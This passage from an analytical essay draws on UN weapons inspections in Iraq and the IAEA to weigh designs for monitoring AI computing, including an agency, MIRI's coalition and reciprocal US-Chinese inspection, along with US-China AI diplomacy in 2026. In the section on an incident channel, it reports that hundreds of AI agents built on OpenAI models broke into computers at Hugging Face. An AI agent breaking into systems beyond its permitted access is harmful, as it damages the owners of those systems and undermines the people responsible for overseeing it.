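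US Vice President Dick Cheney said publicly that ElBaradei was wrong. The inspectors could not force any government to accept their conclusions, and supporters of the war could point to UNMOVIC's own suspicions about anthrax. But the findings may have had some influence, since the United States and Britain failed to win the Council's approval for the invasion.

Iran made the opposite complaint in June 2025, when Israel attacked it a day after the IAEA's Board found Iran in breach of its obligations. Iranian officials accused Rafael Grossi, the agency's director general, of bias and said his reporting had prepared the way for the attack. Some also alleged that the agency had passed information to Israel. Grossi replied that his inspectors had found no proof of a systematic effort to build a weapon. He also said that military action was a political decision and that an inspection report could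 hardly be a basis for it.

Inspectors cannot fully protect themselves against this kind of accusation. If the IAEA had softened its report to avoid giving Israel an argument, it would have misled every other government about Iran. The agency can limit the danger by keeping its reports to technical facts and by correcting governments that exaggerate them, as Grossi did.

### The reforms after UNSCOM

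The Amorim panel's March 1999 report to the United Nations suggested ways to make the inspectors in Iraq more independent. The panel wanted most of them to be UN employees, whom the UN Charter forbids to take instructions from any government. Governments would give intelligence to the inspectors but receive none in return. A single press contact would handle the media, and inspectors would leave political judgements to the Security Council.

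The panel also suggested turning the commission into a supervising body of technical experts, UN officials and representatives of Council members. It would meet at least every three months, advise the executive chairman and consider Iraq's complaints about inspections. A country without a permanent seat on the Council might preside. The chairman could still take urgent matters straight to the Council.

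The Council adopted much of this advice when it created UNMOVIC in December 1999. It also set up a College of Commissioners, but the executive chairman presided over the College, and members served as individuals. The table compares the two organisations, based on UNMOVIC's own account.

| | UNSCOM | UNMOVIC | Drawback of the reform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | Mostly lent and paid by governments | UN employees, with a roster of trained inspectors from more than 50 countries | Fewer free specialists from governments |
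| Funding | Donations and frozen Iraqi assets, then a share of Iraq's oil revenue from 1996 | A share of Iraq's oil revenue, with an annual budget | Depended on UN control of Iraq's oil sales |
| Intelligence | No strict one-way rule | One-way, through a single office | May have discouraged governments from sharing |
| Commissioners | Met twice a year, and some joined inspections | Met quarterly to review reports and advise on policy | Some expressed national views |
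| Analysis | Done by the staff who ran inspections | Done by a separate division | Competition for experienced people |

In 1991 UNSCOM's chairman complained to the Council that he had no approved budget, and he spent much of his time asking governments for money. From 1996 the UN set aside 0.8 per cent of Iraq's oil revenue for the inspectors. UNSCOM estimated that a future monitoring system would need $50 million a year for staff, which at that rate would have required about $6.3 billion a year in oil sales. This funding made the inspectors less dependent on donors, but it was possible only because the Council controlled Iraq's exports.

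UNMOVIC could also buy its own equipment. UNSCOM had relied almost entirely on governments for satellite imagery, but UNMOVIC bought commercial images that showed details as small as 60 centimetres across. It still used some government aircraft and images, but it could compare those images with ones it had chosen itself.

The staffing reform involved a harder trade-off, because in the early years many governments had lent UNSCOM their best experts without charge. People who have made biological or chemical weapons in bulk are rare, and most come from a few countries. UNMOVIC kept about a third of the experienced staff and gave new inspectors several weeks of training, whereas UNSCOM had given its chief inspectors three days and the others none. But UNMOVIC had two years to prepare because Iraq refused to admit it, and a new monitoring body might have to start work at once.

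Governments that supply intelligence usually want to know whether it was useful. UNMOVIC's one-way rule denied them most of that feedback, and UNMOVIC accepted that some may have held information back as a result, though it could not tell how much. The rule could stop inspectors from trading information with a government, but that was only part of the problem UNSCOM had faced. A government could still secretly fit a listening device to equipment it had donated.

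UNMOVIC planned to have staff alternate between inspections and analysis, but it had too few experienced people for the rotation to work. It thought more favourably of its college of commissioners, which gave Council members an informal place to raise concerns before a public dispute. The commissioners were supposed to be independent, but UNMOVIC seems to have found it useful that some of them spoke for their governments.

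### Did closer supervision protect Iraq?

The Washington Institute, an American think tank, sharply criticized these reforms before UNMOVIC began inspecting. It argued that the Council had shifted its attention from controlling Iraq to supervising the executive chairman, and that UNMOVIC could succeed only with the Council's support. It also reported that some Council members were pressing Blix not to hire experienced arms-control specialists, to placate Iraq.

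UNSCOM had also faced such pressure. In 1996 its chairman agreed with Iraq on special procedures for entering sites that Iraq considered sensitive, and the United States complained that this was a concession. A supervising college would have given both sides a regular opportunity to press their case.

UNMOVIC's later ruling against the Al Samoud-2 missile is evidence against part of the criticism, because Iraq and its sympathisers on the Council would have preferred a different result. The ruling shows that a closely supervised body can reach an unwelcome conclusion. But an invasion force was waiting near Iraq's border at the time, so the ruling does not show that UNMOVIC would have done the same without a threat of war.

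The reforms also had little effect on the divisions in the Council that Iraq had learned to exploit. UNMOVIC observed that disagreements became more likely the longer inspections lasted. Standing monitoring is meant to last indefinitely, so its designers should expect such disagreements.

### Why the Council closed UNMOVIC

UNMOVIC never returned to Iraq after the invasion, and the Iraq Survey Group searched for weapons instead. UNMOVIC's staff in New York kept studying satellite images and writing up what the body had learned, and Iraq paid for this work.

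By 2007 the government UNMOVIC was created to monitor no longer existed, and the new Iraqi government asked the Council to end UNMOVIC's mandate. The United States and Britain told the Council that they had taken all appropriate steps to find and eliminate Iraq's known weapons, and they sponsored the resolution that closed UNMOVIC. The Council also returned the unspent money to Iraq.

Closing UNMOVIC was reasonable given the situation in Iraq, but the UN lost its only standing body of trained inspectors for missiles and biological weapons. In 2006 an international commission chaired by Blix had recommended that the Security Council keep a small technical unit able to organise inspections anywhere, but the Council did not create one. The Council had set up UNMOVIC only for Iraq, so UNMOVIC had no other work to justify its existence once Iraq's government changed.

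### Monitoring veto holders and private companies

The Security Council could impose monitoring on Iraq because Iraq had no veto. An agreement on AI would have to cover the United States and China, which both have one. Either could veto the creation of a monitoring body or any penalty for its own violations. If both agreed to a body with no expiry date, neither could end its mandate alone, but either could still close its data centres to inspectors.

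Private companies own most of the sites in the United States, and an international body cannot order them to admit inspectors, so governments would have to pass laws requiring it. The OPCW, which inspects private chemical plants, offers a precedent. But the 1998 American law implementing the Chemical Weapons Convention allows the president to refuse an inspection on national security grounds and forbids inspectors to send samples abroad for analysis. A similar law for data centres could let a government promise access in a treaty and then refuse it at the most important sites.

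Companies would also be reluctant to trust inspectors with trade secrets. UNMOVIC admitted that neither UN commission had kept a satisfactory register of its material, and that some documents had been lost or stolen. It also said that expecting full cooperation from private firms was naïve. AI companies would have far more to protect than those firms, which were suppliers with nothing of their own under inspection.

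Hiring would be difficult too. Most of the people who best understand large AI systems work for the companies a monitor would inspect, and many would expect to return to them. UNSCOM faced suspicion because its inspectors might be loyal to their governments, and an AI monitor's staff might also be loyal to a former or future employer. Rules against owning shares in an inspected company and a waiting period before taking a job there would reduce this problem but make recruitment harder.

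### Three ways to organise a computing monitor

Proposals for an AI monitor fall roughly into three designs: an international agency like the IAEA, a coalition of willing states that runs its own monitoring, and mutual inspections between the United States and China. The third column of the table describes a coalition like the one in MIRI's draft agreement.

| | Agency like the IAEA | Coalition | Reciprocal US-Chinese inspection |
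|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays? | All members, in fixed shares, plus voluntary contributions | Not settled, presumably the members | Each government pays its own inspectors |
| Who appoints? | A board and a general conference choose the head, who appoints the staff | Not settled, though the United States and China would place auditors in companies | Each government chooses its own inspectors, and the other can object to individuals |
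| Who can end it? | No single state, but any state can leave | The members, and a leading member could cripple it by leaving | Either government |
| Who acts on a finding? | The board, then the Security Council | Coalition members, with sanctions or force | The government that made the finding |

#### An agency like the IAEA

No country on the IAEA's 35-member Board has a veto, so a hostile government needs allies to block a finding. But money and access give states leverage. The United States pays about a quarter of the agency's regular budget, and the agency relied on voluntary contributions for much of its monitoring in Iran. States can also reject individual inspectors. In September 2023, Iran barred several of the agency's most experienced inspectors, who made up about a third of the core group working there, according to Director General Rafael Grossi.

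A deeper flaw in the comparison is that the five states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear powers, including the United States and China, choose which of their civilian sites to offer for IAEA inspection. Their weapons programmes are outside the system. A body that copied the IAEA too closely would have the fewest powers in the United States and China, where it would need them most.

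*Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) compares 24 IAEA tools with possible equivalents for AI, without arguing for or against a new agency. Krawec considers confidential inventories of data-centre hardware a sound idea but not very feasible for now, because no central body has the power to demand them from companies. She rates voluntary reporting by AI companies as moderately feasible.

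Her most practical suggestion is a public database of news, patents, research and shipping information, which independent researchers could build without any government's permission. The Security Council could not veto it, and a state could not block it by expelling inspectors from data centres, because it would not rely on inspections. But without access to data centres, the database could not show what their chips were doing.

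#### MIRI's coalition

A coalition could start work without the Security Council. In a post responding to the objection that countries would cheat on its draft agreement, MIRI suggests that the United States and China each place a few auditors inside companies that used to do AI research. It compares them to the two resident inspectors the American regulator keeps at every nuclear power plant. If the auditors or other monitors found a covert project, coalition members would begin with diplomacy and sanctions, and could ultimately destroy its infrastructure. They could threaten countries outside the agreement with the same measures.

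This design gives the monitors' findings more force than a report to a divided Council would have, but it also makes a mistaken finding much more dangerous. MIRI expects monitors to miss some chips, and the post's writer guesses that these would be equivalent to between 10,000 and 500,000 H100s. A violator could complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about six days with 500,000 H100s, or in nine and a half months with 10,000. Coalition members might have to decide whether to bomb a country without knowing which end of that range was closer to the truth.

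The rules would be open to dispute as well. MIRI wants to ban research that would make AI systems more capable or cheaper to train, but admits that it has no precise definition of such research yet. UNMOVIC, the UN's inspection body in Iraq, found that both sides can exploit vague wording in a mandate, and recommended making mandates as specific as possible and adjusting them later.

MIRI argues that leaders would agree to intrusive checks, and pay billions of dollars to improve them, if they came to believe that superintelligent AI could kill everyone. It does not claim that governments would accept its plan today. MIRI may be right, but whether the coalition lasted would then depend on leaders in every major member continuing to share that fear. If one government became convinced that the danger had passed, the others would have to choose between threatening a nuclear power and letting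 it leave.

#### Reciprocal inspection

The United States and the Soviet Union inspected each other under the INF Treaty without asking a neutral body to judge the results. The Soviet Union knew that the inspectors at Votkinsk worked for the American government and could plan its security accordingly. A scandal like UNSCOM's is less likely when neither side pretends that the inspectors are impartial. Each side also has a reason not to abuse its access, because the other can retaliate at the sites it inspects.

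Reciprocity works best when both sides have similar things to lose. Chris McGuire, a former American official quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, says that the United States leads in AI but that China is close enough to believe it can catch up. American companies would therefore worry that Chinese inspectors might learn how to close the gap. China might worry that American inspectors would help the United States tighten its chip controls.

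Either government could also end the arrangement. The United States left the INF Treaty in August 2019 after accusing Russia of deploying a banned missile, which Russia denied. No neutral inspectors could examine the evidence and help other countries decide whom to believe. There would also be no neutral inspectors to examine an accusation about a hidden training run, and other governments would have no part in the inspections even if their own security depended on the answer.

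A mixed system could cover some of these gaps. The United States and China could inspect each other's most sensitive sites, while an international secretariat counted chips at factories and published its own technical conclusions. The secretariat would need an open-ended mandate, several years of funding in advance and the right to buy its own instruments, but not access to every company's secrets. Governments would still decide on punishment, but a government that rejected a finding would have to do so in public and against evidence from more than one source.

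### The politics in late 2026

Political interest in slowing or controlling AI grew in 2026, but governments did not agree to let outsiders check what they were doing. A letter in July asked for tools to pace AI development. In late September, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel to communicate about AI incidents, according to a White House account reported in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). They also agreed to hold talks on "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that these talks were due to take place by November.

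A channel for reporting incidents is much less intrusive than monitoring, since each government decides what to tell the other, but it still requires preparation. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both countries would first need rules requiring their own companies to report serious incidents. They would then have to agree which incidents were serious enough to share, and would probably need technical staff to run the channel. He thought a likely trigger would be an AI agent breaking into computers in either country, as hundreds of agents built with OpenAI's models had done at the AI platform Hugging Face.

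If governments built these reporting systems, monitors might later get declarations from them. But McGuire thought the September agreement might already be close to the most that relations between the two countries could support.

In November the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, announced that the US and China had begun a dialogue on AI. He expected the two governments to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state news agency Sputnik. Exchanging methods can help each country test its own models, but it doesn't give either country the right to see the other's results.

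Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen, China, on 19 November, during a summit of Asian and Pacific countries. Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*, citing Chinese state media, reports that Xi called for closer coordination to keep AI under human control. In his speech to the summit, Trump opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting*.

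A day later, Trump told reporters in Washington that he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that nobody had announced what the guardrails would contain, when the two governments would negotiate them or how they would apply. Together with his speech, the announcement suggests that Trump was more open to a bargain with China than to a new international agency. If he accepted inspection at all, that preference would favour reciprocal inspection over the other two designs.

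Bessent's one example of what the leaders had agreed was an understanding that no major military operation should begin without human involvement (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). He did not mention any way to check whether either country was complying. Such a check would be hard to devise, because a person may approve an attack without having any real influence on the decision.

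Xi has been warmer than Trump about international cooperation. In July he told a conference in Shanghai that AI should not be "a solo performance by a single country", according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). The cooperation he described consisted of sharing open-source AI and helping developing countries, which does not commit China to admitting inspectors.

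Meanwhile, on 16 November, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips in other countries that Chinese users could rent, according to AsiaOne. Bessent also said that China was ordering few of the H200 chips it could still buy because it was trying to build up its own chip industry. If that continues, monitors will learn less about China's computing power from export records and will depend more on access to Chinese factories.

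KJZZ reports that Trump also said he would not allow American companies to build data centres abroad. If he carried out that threat, more of those companies' new chips would be in the United States, where foreign inspectors would need his government's consent to reach them.

On 15 November the United States and nine partners, including Japan, South Korea, India and Britain, signed a declaration on protecting sensitive technology and supply chains. Asianet Newsable's list of signatories omits Taiwan, where TSMC makes most advanced AI chips, and the Netherlands, where ASML is based. A coalition would need both to count chips at the factory. The declaration also concerns security among partners, and it would need a very different purpose to support inspections that China might accept.

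By late November 2026, neither the United States nor China had publicly agreed to let the other, or an international body, inspect its data centres. No other government was known to have accepted intrusive monitoring of its AI computing. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.
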